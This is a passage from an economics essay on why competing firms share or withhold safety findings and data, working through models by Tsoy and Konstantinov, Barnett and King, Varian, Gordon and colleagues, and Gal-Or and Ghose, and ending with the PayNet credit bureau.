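| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 87.5 | 23% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.5 | Impossible |

In the last row, the player with more tokens is the less productive one. If both players give everything, this player starts the round with 75 tokens and ends with 72.5. No threat of future retaliation can make full cooperation worthwhile for this player, who would be better off if neither contributed.

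Participants in the experiment behaved much as the model suggests. Contributions were substantially higher when the richer player was also more productive, and these pairs produced the largest surplus of the five versions. Hauser and colleagues report that most richer players in these pairs matched the percentage their partners gave, contributing all 75 of their tokens, for example, when the poorer player contributed all 25. When the richer player was less productive, no clear norm emerged, and that player often matched only the number of tokens, giving 25 in return for 25.

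So a large member may carry most of the burden without complaint if the group accepts equal percentages as fair and the large member still comes out ahead. But Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation fails if one player has too large a share of the endowment. For two players with a productivity of 1.6, the limit is 80%, even if another round is certain.

### From allies and players to competing firms

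The two norms would produce pools of very different sizes in the club of firms A, B and C. If each firm reported everything it held, A would report 80 findings and C 10, and the pool would reach 100. If A reported only as many as C, the pool would contain at most 50, even if B reported everything. Matching might be more tempting in a club that counts reports, since ten reports from each member would look like an even exchange.

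But findings are nonrival, so A still has them after sharing them, whereas a player gives up each token contributed. A can therefore end up worse off, like the player who started with 75 tokens and finished with 72.5, only if its rivals use the findings against it. Unlike the loss of a contributed token, that loss depends on who the other members are.

Findings also do not add up the way tokens do. A poor player's 25 tokens are as useful to a rich player as to anyone else, but a club's leader learns the least from the pool. The leader therefore has less to lose than a rich player in these experiments if the others withdraw, so it is harder for them to hold it to an agreement.

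Joint products may encourage firms to discover flaws, but they do little to encourage firms to share them. An army raised for a country's own purposes deters the common enemy whether or not the country wants to help its allies, but a firm that finds a flaw for its own purposes may never report it to the pool.

Rivalry is the largest difference between these tests and a club of firms. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a firm's competitors are better off if it goes bankrupt, whereas an ally's defeat strengthens the common enemy. Few of the players in these experiments had any reason to fear another player's success. *Brothers in Arms* (2010) comes closer to the firms' situation because it studied laboratory alliances whose members might later fight each other over the winnings. Members free-rode much less than standard theory predicts, and the possibility of a later fight did not discourage them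 from spending against the outside enemy. However, their solidarity could fade quickly once that enemy was gone.

This is somewhat encouraging for firms that face the same attackers. But a rival that learns a finding can keep using it to compete, whereas ammunition already fired at an enemy can't help an ally in a later quarrel.

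## When a firm with more data gains by refusing to share

Olson's estate owner doesn't mind that her neighbours pay less tax because of her. A firm that shares information with competitors may mind helping them a great deal, since they can use the information to take its customers. If the firm with the most information also has little to learn from the others, it may do best by sharing nothing.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, worked out when a firm with more data gains by refusing to share it. They study training data, the records from which software learns to make predictions. In their running example, a city's taxi companies record their trips and use the records to schedule drivers. A company with more records wastes less of its drivers' time, so each kilometre costs it less.

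### Two taxi companies

A company with n records has an expected cost per kilometre of

c(n) = a + b/n<sup>β</sup>

Here a is the cost with perfect predictions, and b/n<sup>β</sup> is the extra cost of imperfect ones. The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for easier tasks. If a company only has to estimate how long an average kilometre takes, β is 1, and doubling the records halves the extra cost. For software that sorts cases into categories, a standard bound from learning theory suggests a β of 1/2, so halving the extra cost would take four times as many records. In both cases the first thousand records save far more than the next thousand.

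The similarity of the companies' services is γ. At 0, neither company's sales affect the other's price, and near 1, customers treat the two services as almost interchangeable. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has this backwards, but the definition and the theorems agree that a higher γ means more similar products.)

Suppose that each company decides how many kilometres to offer and the market then sets the prices, which economists call Cournot competition. The leader has n<sub>L</sub> records and the smaller company n<sub>S</sub>, and they can either pool everything or share nothing. Pooling raises the leader's profit if

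(2 − γ) × (1/n<sub>L</sub><sup>β</sup> − 1/(n<sub>L</sub> + n<sub>S</sub>)<sup>β</sup>) > γ × (1/n<sub>S</sub><sup>β</sup> − 1/n<sub>L</sub><sup>β</sup>)

The left side is the leader's gain from learning. Its second bracket is the fall in the leader's own extra cost. The factor 2 − γ is smaller when the services are similar, because the rival's costs fall to the same level and competition removes part of the leader's gain. The right side is the leader's loss from giving up its cost advantage. Before pooling, its costs were lower than its rival's by the amount in the bracket, and afterwards they are equal. This advantage is worth more when the services are similar. For the smaller company the right side is negative, because it starts with higher costs than its rival, so it always wants to pool.

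This simplifies to the condition that twice the fall in the leader's cost must exceed γ times the fall in its rival's.

The constant b does not appear in the condition. If every record saved ten times as much money, both sides of the condition would be ten times larger and the leader would make the same choice. So a leader may withhold very valuable data for the same reason it withholds trivial data.

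Suppose the leader has a million records, γ is 0.8 and β is 1. A kilometre costs 50 cents with perfect predictions and 51 cents with a million records, and no customer would pay more than a dollar for it. The effect of pooling depends on how many records the smaller company brings.

| Smaller company's records | Fall in leader's cost | Fall in smaller company's cost | Change in leader's profit | Change in smaller company's profit |
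|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.09 cents | 9.09 cents | −20% | +108% |
| 500,000 | 0.33 cents | 1.33 cents | −1.3% | +8.6% |
| 800,000 | 0.44 cents | 0.69 cents | +1.1% | +3.6% |

In the first row, the leader learns almost nothing and its rival catches up completely. The leader gains only in the last row, where its rival was already close behind. Even in the first row, the two companies' combined profit rises by 15%, so the smaller one could in principle pay the leader to share.

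### How much data a rival must hold

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the leader will pool only with a rival that holds more than some minimum share of their combined data. For β = 1 their criterion gives that minimum by simple arithmetic. If the rival holds a fraction x of the combined data, the condition becomes

(2 − γ)x² + 2γx − γ > 0

and the leader pools if

x > (√(2γ) − γ)/(2 − γ)

Equivalently, the rival must have at least √(γ/2) times as many records as the leader. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices instead of quantities.

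| γ | Smallest share of combined data | Rival's data relative to the leader's | Smallest share if firms set prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 63% | 0.43 |
| Near 1 | 0.41 | 71% | 0.50 |

Firms that set prices compete harder, and if their products are almost identical, the leader will pool only with a rival that has as much data as it does. Even when competition is weak (γ = 0.1), the leader will pool only if the rival has at least 22% as much data.

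Harder tasks make the leader somewhat more willing to share data, because additional records remain useful for longer. The effect is small, and the similarity of the products matters much more. At a γ of 0.8, lowering β from 1 to 1/2 reduces the smallest acceptable share from 0.39 to 0.37, and no task, however hard, would bring it below about 0.35.

*Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026) finds a similar pattern among firms that could exchange early signals of demand shocks. As the market becomes more sensitive, firms with high information power become less willing to join a sharing platform, while firms with high costs become more willing.

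### Sharing part of the data

The leader can also share only part of its data. Tsoy and Konstantinov let each firm share any fraction, and assume that the two agree on the fractions that maximise the product of their gains in profit. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of how two parties compromise.

The smaller firm then shares all its data, while the fraction the leader shares depends on how unequal the firms are. When γ is 0.8 and β is 1, a firm with a tenth of the leader's data gets about 0.13% of the leader's data in return. This figure comes from the leading term of the paper's formula, which is accurate when data can save only a small part of the firms' margin. The smaller firm would get 16% if it had half as much data as the leader, and 85% if it had 80% as much.

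Under the first of these bargains, the smaller taxi company gives 100,000 records and receives about 1,300. Even though it gives far more than it gets, its cost falls 1.45 times as much as the leader's. A company with few records can reduce its costs noticeably with a few more, while another 100,000 hardly help a company that has a million. If the leader had to give more than about 2,300 records, it would be better off with no deal.

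An even swap would therefore be a bad deal for the leader. If the companies exchanged 100,000 records each, the smaller one's cost would fall by 5 cents and the leader's by less than a tenth of a cent. Some players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment gave 25 tokens in return for 25, but a leader that did the same here would lose money.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, reach a compatible result for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, such as search engines. As long as firms can share different amounts, some exchange makes all of them better off, and a contract that equalises their gains is one way to find it. So competition rarely rules out all sharing, but it reverses the burden that Olson predicted, because the small firm contributes all its data and the large one almost none.

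### When sharing shrinks the industry's profits

The taxi companies' combined profit rose when they pooled because lower costs let them sell more. Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider a market that can't grow like that, because customers spend a fixed sum on two identical services, whatever the price. Each firm's profit depends only on its costs relative to its rival's. Pooling makes the costs equal and leaves each firm with a quarter of what customers spend. The firm with more data earns more than that without pooling, so it refuses to share even if its rival has 99% as much data.

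Equal firms can also lose by sharing. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model two identical firms whose machines improve with use, such as warehouse robots. If the firms pool their data, both produce more and the price falls. In the simplest version, where the number of machines is fixed, pooling pays only if the industry's total revenue rises. If pooling raises output by 10% and this lowers the price by 20%, revenue drops by 12%, so both firms would rather learn separately. Tong and Manea expect this most often for necessities, because people don't buy much more of them when they get cheaper.

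In the most lopsided case, one firm has all the data. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, place one shop at each end of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. A customer would pay, say, $16 to avoid travelling the whole length of the street. One shop knows where every customer lives and can offer each a personal price that just beats the other shop's. The uninformed shop has to charge everyone the same price.

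Without sharing, the informed shop earns an average of $9 per customer in the market and the uninformed shop earns $2. If the informed shop shares all its data, both can make personal offers to every customer, and each earns $4. The uninformed shop gains only $2 and the informed shop loses $5, so no price for the data would make the deal worthwhile for both. Sharing here mostly makes the shops compete harder for the same customers, who end up better off, and doesn't lower either shop's costs.

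But the informed shop can profit by sharing selectively. If it reveals the locations of nearly all the customers who live closer to its rival, the rival makes them personal offers and raises its posted price, which now applies only to the few customers nearest the rival. The higher posted price gives customers at the other end of the street a worse alternative, so the informed shop can charge them more. Profits approach $12 for the informed shop and $4 for its rival, while customers are about $4 worse off on average than without sharing. A competition authority may therefore want to stop an exchange that every member likes.

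### Smaller firms that pool without the leader

With three or more firms, the smaller ones can pool without the leader. Suppose firms A, B and C hold 80, 30 and 10 findings, and these work like taxi records, with a β of 1. In the Cournot model, A would agree to a full pool only if γ were below about 0.05, meaning that the firms hardly competed. At a γ of 0.8, C would pool with either of the others, but neither would pool with C, and A would not pool even with B alone.

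If C held 25 findings instead of 10, B would pool with C and A would stay out. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that this pattern is general when any firm may join a sharing treaty. If one firm joins, every firm with less data also joins, and the largest firms may stay out.

A can't stop the others from pooling, and its lead shrinks when they do, which can eventually lead it to join. If the other two built up a joint pool of about 61 findings, none of which A already had, A would do better to join them than to stay outside with its 80. The smaller members' best way to win over a leader may be to build a pool that the leader would gain from joining.

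A very strong outsider can also make smaller firms more willing to share with each other. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) describes two retailers who try to guess which of two goods each customer wants. A customer buys only from a seller who offers the right good, and picks one at random if several do. Suppose there are 600 customers. Both retailers guess right for 360 of them, each retailer alone is right about another 102, and neither is right about the last 36. Their combined data would identify which good every customer wants.

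| Sales per retailer | No sharing | Sharing only about the 36 customers | Sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two retailers alone | 282 | 300 | 300 |
| With a giant that always guesses right | 171 | 183 | 200 |

When the two retailers are the only sellers, sharing data about customers whom only one of them understands moves sales from one to the other without adding any. When the giant also competes, such a customer is equally likely to buy from the retailer that understands them or from the giant. If sharing lets both retailers make the right offer, their combined chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. The extra sales come from the giant, whose total falls from 258 to 200.

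The retailers in this example are equally well informed. If one understands far more customers than the other, full sharing may hurt the better-informed retailer, and in the best arrangement the weaker retailer shares everything while the stronger one shares only part of its data. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also find cases in which a giant makes sharing less attractive, but only where the retailers' combined data can't identify every customer's taste.

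*Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) gives another reason why firms might keep sharing. In a market with many similar firms, a firm that opts out loses access to what all the others know. This threat is much weaker against a leader, which has the least to learn from the others.

### Why a pool can break up

Firms that agree to share data may later leave the exchange. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, call an exchange stable if no group of firms could all win more customers by leaving and sharing only among themselves. They assume that the remaining firms would respond in the most damaging way, by sharing all their data with one another.

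They find that a stable exchange always exists if every customer goes to the firm with the best predictions, but may not exist if weaker firms keep some customers. This is surprising because a winner-take-all market seems like the worst place for cooperation.

Their example has three firms with equally useful data. Firms 1 and 2 exchange everything with each other, leave out firm 3, and have half the market each. Firm 3 could offer firm 1 all its data and ask for only a little in return. In a winner-takes-all market, firm 3 has no reason to do this, because it would still be behind firm 1 and so have no customers. It does have a reason if weaker firms keep some customers. Suppose market shares are proportional to accuracy, and accuracy depends only on the data a firm receives from others. If firm 1 switches to firm 3 and gives it a tenth of its data, firm 1's share rises from 50% to 91%,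 firm 3 gets the other 9%, and firm 2 gets nothing. Firm 2 could then make firm 1 a better offer.

Sharing everything among all three is not stable either. Any two of them could exclude the third and each raise their share of the market from a third to a half. Firms have less to gain by leaving a larger exchange. Tang and colleagues' formula implies that in a market with very many firms, no group could raise every member's share by more than about 21% by leaving a full exchange. They also show that stable exchanges exist if cooperating firms must split their revenue equally.

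Firm 3's offer resembles the taxi companies' bargain, in which the smaller firm gave everything and got little in return. A leader with several smaller rivals might get such offers from all of them. In most real markets customers do not all choose the best product, so lopsided side deals are probably a risk for an information club. But a firm can't take back a finding that its partners have already learned, so its departure hurts them less than the model implies.

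### How far safety findings behave like training data

These models mostly describe data that makes a product cheaper or better. Safety findings may work differently, mostly in ways that make a leader more willing to share.

A leader with 80 findings may still badly need the 81st because each finding is distinct, whereas a company with a million interchangeable training records has little use for another thousand. Suppose that each new finding reduces the cost of serving a customer by the same amount, however many a firm already has. Full pooling gives A 20 new findings, B 70 and C 90. In the Cournot model, A would then agree to pool if γ was below 0.29, up from 0.05 when findings behaved like taxi records, but would still refuse if the products were more similar. If one of the findings that only C holds is worth fifty ordinary ones, A would agree unless the products were almost identical,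 with a γ above 0.98.

So the thresholds for taxi records are a poor guide to how many findings a smaller member needs. One important finding can be enough, but A would have to know or guess that C had one.

The leader's loss from sharing a finding also depends on whether the finding lowers a rival's cost per sale or saves it a one-off expense. In the taxi model, the leader loses because sharing lowers its rival's cost per kilometre, which leads the rival to offer more kilometres and pushes prices down. A finding that spares a rival a one-off clean-up bill of $10 million makes the rival richer, but it doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so the rival has no new reason to cut its prices or expand. The leader would lose little by sharing such a finding, unless the bill would have driven the rival out of the market or delayed its next product. A finding that reduces fraud on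 every transaction is much more like a taxi record, because it lowers the rival's cost per sale.

Some findings give a rival only a brief advantage. Tong and Manea find that sharing does less harm to a firm's competitive position when learning levels off early. Learning about a particular flaw levels off almost at once, since a firm that has fixed the flaw gains little from hearing about it again. The rival might also have found the flaw on its own a few months later. A good method of looking for flaws is worth more to a rival, which can use it on every later product. A leader would therefore probably share the flaws it finds more readily than its methods of finding them.

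Other findings may be more sensitive than training data. Rivals can learn from a report of a product's dangerous capability that the capability is possible, and perhaps how to build it. If they could sell a safer version of the product, the report would help them compete directly. Sharing would also help rivals if customers chose mainly on safety, because every flaw a rival fixed would make its product more attractive.

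Tsoy and Konstantinov acknowledge that their model leaves out damage to a firm's reputation from refusing to share. Few people would think less of a taxi company for keeping its trip records private, but many would if it knew of a brake defect in a common car and told nobody. The model also leaves out accident spillover, the harm that one firm's accident does to other firms in the industry. A leader whose business would suffer from a rival's accident has a reason to share even if it learns nothing in return.

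## What a leader gains when its rivals have fewer accidents

An accident at one maker of chemicals, cars or medicines can frighten the others' customers or bring in regulations that apply to the whole industry. There is little reason to include this kind of spillover in models of commercial data, because a taxi company loses nothing when its rival schedules drivers badly.

### How one firm's accident harms the others

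Share prices reflect what investors expect a firm to earn, so researchers can use them to estimate what one firm's accident costs its rivals. Barnett and King (2008) cite several such estimates in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. When a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors, then the largest American carmaker, lost more than the company that made them. Makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after a deadly case of tampering with the painkiller Tylenol.

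One firm's accident hurts its rivals partly because outsiders can't easily tell a careful firm from a careless one. The US government, for example, could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer for the clean-up. The harm to rivals is probably worse when the technology is unfamiliar. Barnett and King cite Slovic and Weber's observation that a train wreck can kill many people without much public reaction, because people understand trains. A small incident at a nuclear waste repository may have immense consequences if people take it as a sign of disasters to come.

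In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the shares of American electric utilities fell as a group. When Barnett and King were writing almost thirty years later, regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant in the United States. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to oversee safety at one another's plants. Its first chairman recalled realising that an event at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees recorded the remark in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about the institute.

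Nuclear utilities had unusually little to lose by helping one another, since most sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers. We therefore can't learn from INPO's history whether the benefit of avoiding spillover from rivals' accidents would outweigh a large competitive loss.

Chemical companies do compete, and they had a far worse disaster in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said that his company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. The industry's American trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part from 1990.

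Barnett and King studied 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For 92 accidents that each injured or killed someone, they measured how far other firms' share prices departed from their expected values over the next five days. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. Accidents did more harm to other firms after Bhopal than before it, and less once Responsible Care had begun. The programme also seems to have reduced the harm that an accident at a participating firm did to the rest of the industry.

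It is less clear that Responsible Care made the plants safer. Earlier studies cited by Barnett and King found that members cut pollution no faster than other firms. But members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. So spillover may have fallen mainly because each accident alarmed the public less.

The firms at fault in the 92 accidents lost only about 1% of their value on average, and their rivals presumably lost less. A leader would therefore have little reason to give away valuable findings to prevent ordinary accidents at other firms. The risk of a rare disaster might be reason enough, but there are few such disasters to study.

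Still, some firms are willing to contribute to protection that others also enjoy. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* uses ten years of data on the chemical industry to examine whether firms join a self-regulation programme to maintain an institution that benefits the whole industry or to gain a benefit reserved for participants. The evidence fits the first explanation better.

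### When a rival's accident helps

An accident can also send a firm's customers to its competitors. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) mentions the online retailer Egghead, which faced a customer backlash after hackers broke into its systems in 2000. Egghead eventually filed for bankruptcy, and its former customers presumably bought their computers elsewhere. The paper distinguishes loyal customers, who buy from one firm or not at all, from switchers, who will buy from a competitor. A firm that suffers a breach can lose both kinds of customer, but its rival gains only the switchers.

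The Congressional Research Service compared how the share prices of Target and three other retailers changed from the day before news broke of Target's 2013 data breach until three months later. Target's shares rose by 19%, Costco's rose by 9%, Walmart's fell by 3% and Best Buy's fell by 22%. These prices give no sign that investors expected the competitors to gain at Target's expense. But four share prices over three months are weak evidence either way, because so much else was happening in retail.

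A rival's share price reflects both effects. General Motors may have won some buyers from Ford after a recall, but investors evidently expected it to lose more than it gained. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people blame the company or the product. Customers of a hacked shop can buy the same goods from another shop, but people who are afraid of nuclear power don't switch to a company with a better-run reactor.

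### Finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

How much a shared finding helps the industry depends on how the firms' efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) describes three possibilities, using city walls as the example. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' work together, total effort counts, as it did with the property owners' weeks of lobbying. If the wall protects the city only as well as its lowest section, safety is a weakest-link good, and the smallest effort decides the result. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, safety is a best-shot good, and the largest effort decides the result. Varian builds on a 1983 article by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who compared how well groups supply each kind of good.

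Discovering a flaw is close to a best-shot good, because only one firm has to find out that a valve sticks in cold weather if it tells the others. In Varian's model, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, as the estate owner did, and the rest free-ride. Fixing the flaw is closer to a weakest-link good, because a single plant with the old valve can have an accident that turns the public against every plant.

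Suppose three firms depend on a weakest-link good, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of units of effort the least careful firm makes. Each unit costs a firm $1 million. Avoiding the disaster is worth $121 million to firm A, $49 million to B and $9 million to C. If only its own effort mattered, A would choose 10 units, B 6 and C 2. Since the smallest effort determines the result, A and B have no reason to do more than C, so all three stop at 2 units and have a 67% chance of avoiding the disaster.

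(They could also get stuck at a lower level, since nobody gains by doing more than the others. Varian thinks the highest of the possible levels is the likely one, because every member prefers it.)

The estate owner could get more lobbying by paying for it herself, but firm A can't make the industry safer by working harder on its own plants. It can, however, share findings that make C's safety work cheaper. If those findings cut C's cost per unit of effort to a quarter of its current level, C will choose 5 units, A and B will match it, and the chance of avoiding the disaster will rise to 83%. That increase is worth about $20 million to A, which spends another $3 million on its own effort, so A gains about $17 million even if it learns nothing itself.

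Real firms depend on each other less than this. An accident usually does most harm to the firm that has it, so A would not really stop at 2 units. But the example gives a leader a reason to pay most attention to the least careful member of the club, even if that member has nothing to offer in return.

Varian also shows that when firms differ in how easily they can make an effort, adding members improves a best-shot good, because a newcomer may be unusually efficient, but worsens a weakest-link good, because a newcomer may be unusually inefficient. A club that admits many small firms may therefore make more discoveries, but it also has more members whose accidents could embarrass the rest.

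People in experiments behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free-riding when the smallest contribution decided the result and the most when the largest one did. If firms behave similarly, a leader will probably have to make most of the discoveries itself but can expect more cooperation in applying them.

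### Whether rivals become safer or just spend less

A firm that receives useful findings may respond by cutting its own safety budget. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each weigh the cost of security against the expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares information, part of its security spending also protects the other.

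In the simplest case, a dollar of the other firm's shared spending protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose that each firm would spend $10 million alone, and that each shares half of its security information. Each then spends only $6.67 million, because it gets another $3.33 million worth of protection from the other. Both firms save a third of their budgets, but neither is any safer. In this case, a leader would not reduce its rival's accidents by sharing its findings.

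The agreement is also unstable. If the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second has to spend $10 million again, half of which still benefits the first. The first firm can then cut its own spending to $5 million. Gordon and colleagues prove that without further incentives neither firm will share anything, so both will spend $10 million again. They also find that firms that do share spend too little on security, because each ignores the protection its spending gives the other.

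Free-riding need not cancel the whole improvement. In another of their examples, the chance of a breach is

1/((x + 1)(y + 1))

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the other firm's spending multiplied by the fraction that it shares. Suppose that both are in millions of dollars and that a breach would cost $100 million. Without sharing, the firm spends $9 million and has a 10% chance of a breach. If y is 3, it cuts its spending to $4 million and the chance falls to 5%. Had it kept its old budget, the chance would have fallen to 2.5%, so free-riding uses up a third of the possible improvement.

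Gordon and colleagues also give an example in which sharing makes a breach slightly more likely, because the firm cuts its spending too much for the shared information to make up the difference. The firm is still better off, since it saves more than the extra risk costs it.

These results exclude accident spillover because Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits or losses. They made this assumption to focus on subtler obstacles to sharing, and they note that a firm that gained from its rival's breach would have another reason not to share. By the same logic, a firm that was harmed by its rival's breach would have a reason to share. They also show that if each firm had to pay for the other's losses, both could make the choices that are best for the pair. Accident spillover has a similar effect, but only for the part of a rival's loss that reaches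 the leader.

### When security brings in customers

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion from a model that includes customers. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and what fraction of their security information to share, then set prices. A firm's investment attracts customers, some of them from its rival. The information it shares raises demand for the rival's product, because customers have more confidence in a firm that can draw on a competitor's experience. But if a firm shares information, news of its own breaches may leak and drive customers away.

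A firm helps its rival win customers because a rival with more demand charges more, which lets the firm raise its own price too.

Suppose each firm charges $100 and sells 100 units. If one firm raises its price by a dollar, it sells one unit fewer and its rival sells 0.8 more. Now suppose the first firm shares information that would bring the second 10 more sales at the old prices. The second raises its price to about $106 and the first to about $102. The first firm's profit rises by 5% and the second's by 12%. Sharing raises the first firm's profit as long as it loses fewer than 4 sales to leaks for every 10 that its rival gains. If the products were less similar, and the rival gained only 0.4 units from a one-dollar increase, the limit would be 2 sales for every 10.

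So similar products make these firms more willing to share, but they made the leading taxi company less willing, because a finding that reassures customers raises the rival's price while trip records lower it. Gal-Or and Ghose find something similar to the taxi result when each sale adds to a firm's security costs and shared information reduces those costs. Firms then have less incentive to share and may free-ride again.

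Sharing and investment also reinforce each other in the main version of the model. A firm that receives more information sells more at a higher price, so further security improvements are worth more to it. It then invests and shares more, and its rival responds in the same way. If one firm can commit first, it shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows the other will follow.

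The benefits rise with a firm's size for much the same reason. An improvement that lets a firm charge a dollar more per sale is worth a million dollars to a firm with a million sales. "Size" here means sales, not findings. In a preliminary extension, Gal-Or and Ghose found that a firm that is better at using shared information may have less reason to share than a less efficient one, and the leader could easily be the more efficient firm.

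The model's result depends on where the rival's new customers come from. In the example, they had not been buying from the first firm. If the rival took those 10 sales from the first firm instead, the first firm's profit would fall by 7%. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge that a firm may not profit from joining if it loses its competitive advantage to a rival with a more trusted product. They also show that neither firm would share information if doing so reduced demand for the recipient's product.

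Other models have produced both kinds of result. According to the review in *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (2017), Hausken found that security investment and sharing are substitutes, while Liu and colleagues found that firms share when their information is complementary and free-ride when one firm's information can replace the other's. Telling a rival about a flaw it would have paid to discover anyway mostly saves it money, whereas telling it about one it would never have found is much more likely to prevent an accident.

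### The leader's decision

A leader gains from sharing if

learning gain + r × S > competitive loss + handling cost

Here r is the fall in the rival's chance of an accident, and S is what that accident would cost the leader, minus any profit from customers the leader would win because of it. The competitive loss arises as in the taxi model, and handling covers the work of preparing a report and keeping it secure.

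Suppose a rival's accident would cost the leader $10 billion. The two columns differ only in how much the shared findings reduce the chance of that accident.

| $ million | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Accident spillover avoided | 100 | 150 |
| Learning gain | 20 | 20 |
| Competitive loss | −150 | −150 |
| Handling | −10 | −10 |
| Net gain from sharing | −40 | 10 |

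The leader withholds its findings in the first case and shares them in the second. It breaks even at 1.4 points. Its learning gain alone would not come close to covering the competitive loss in either case. (In the first case the rival may well gain more than the $40 million that the leader would lose, so a payment could change the decision.)

The table counts the learning gain as a benefit of sharing, which is right only if the leader would lose access to the pool by withholding. If the club lets the leader read everything anyway, the $20 million is no longer a benefit of sharing, and the threshold rises to 1.6 points. The leader would then withhold in both cases.

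Free-riding by the rival can also change whether a leader should share its findings. The leader might expect them to reduce the rival's risk by 1.5 points, and they would if the rival kept its safety budget. If the rival cuts the budget and loses a third of the improvement, as in the example from Gordon and colleagues, the risk falls by only 1 point and the leader should have withheld the findings. It would do better to share findings that come with an obligation to fix the flaw, or at least findings that the rival can't treat as a replacement for its own work.

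The leader may also care who receives the finding. Suppose the 1-point reduction in the first column is the total for two rivals. One is careful and sells a similar product, so the finding reduces its risk by only 0.2 points and costs the leader $110 million in competitive losses. The other is careless and serves different customers, so the finding reduces its risk by 0.8 points and costs the leader $40 million in competitive losses. Sharing with both still costs the leader $40 million overall. Sharing with only the careless firm would gain the leader $30 million, even if the leader learned nothing, but a club that sends every report to every member would not allow this.

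S depends heavily on the leader's sales. In the club of three firms, A had 70% of the industry's customers and B had 20%. Suppose a disaster at C cost A and B money in proportion to their customers. If A lost $10 billion, B would lose about $2.9 billion, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to A but only about $29 million to B. Olson's largest member therefore has a reason to contribute more than the others after all, provided that it also has the most to lose from an accident. A firm with 80% of the findings but only 10% of the customers would value the same reduction at about $14 million and would probably keep its findings to itself.

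If outsiders could tell the firms apart, S might be negative. A leader that would lose $3 billion in a general scare but win $4 billion worth of customers from the rival has a small reason to let the accident happen. Anything that protects careful firms from blame also gives them less reason to help careless ones. If better public relations reduced S from $10 billion to $6 billion, the leader in the second column would lose $50 million by sharing instead of gaining $10 million.

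These calculations all assume that the leader knows r, which is unlikely. It can estimate the competitive loss from its own sales, but nobody sees the accidents that its findings prevented. According to the Congressional Research Service, a council of American information-sharing centres told government auditors that the benefits of sharing are often hard to discern, while the risks and costs are direct and foreseeable. A leader might therefore withhold findings even when it would gain from sharing them.

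## Which firms joined, gave and held back in existing clubs

Firms must decide whether to share information even when they can't calculate whether it will be profitable, and lenders have left the most detailed record of these decisions. A lender knows which of its borrowers pay late, and other lenders want to know this before lending to them. A credit bureau collects payment histories from its members and lets each member look up the others' borrowers, so it is an information club whose findings are credit files.

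### PayNet's rules

PayNet is an American credit bureau for companies that finance trucks, copiers, farm machinery and other equipment, mostly for small businesses. Before it opened in 2001, these lenders regularly made loans without knowing whether the borrower had kept up payments on earlier ones. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, followed 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market.

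PayNet's rules left little room for free-riding. A lender had to share all its past, present and future credit files, which PayNet took directly from the lender's computers and checked against public records and other members' files. PayNet expelled lenders that misreported. A lender could choose only whether and when to join, whereas firm A in the club of three firms could read everything and report nothing.

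The rules also limited what rivals could do with a member's files. Members bought files one at a time, for applicants and existing customers. They could not download files in bulk or search for groups such as reliable truck buyers in Ohio, and the files did not name the lender. A competitor could therefore check a borrower who came to it but could not use the bureau to list another lender's best customers.

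### Which lenders joined first

A lender that joined gave up some protection from competition. Competitors find it risky to make an offer to a borrower whose payment history they can't see, so reliable borrowers tend to stay with their current lender. In return, the lender could see the histories of borrowers it didn't know, which made it safer to lend in new places.

Liberti and colleagues estimated both effects from how often borrowers left their lenders. They treated each combination of a type of equipment and a region as a separate market. In the median market, 3% of borrowers left a lender in any quarter, about half the rate for credit cards. They took a low rate as a sign that outsiders knew too little to compete. (Long contracts or contented customers could also keep the rate low, but two other measures gave similar results.)

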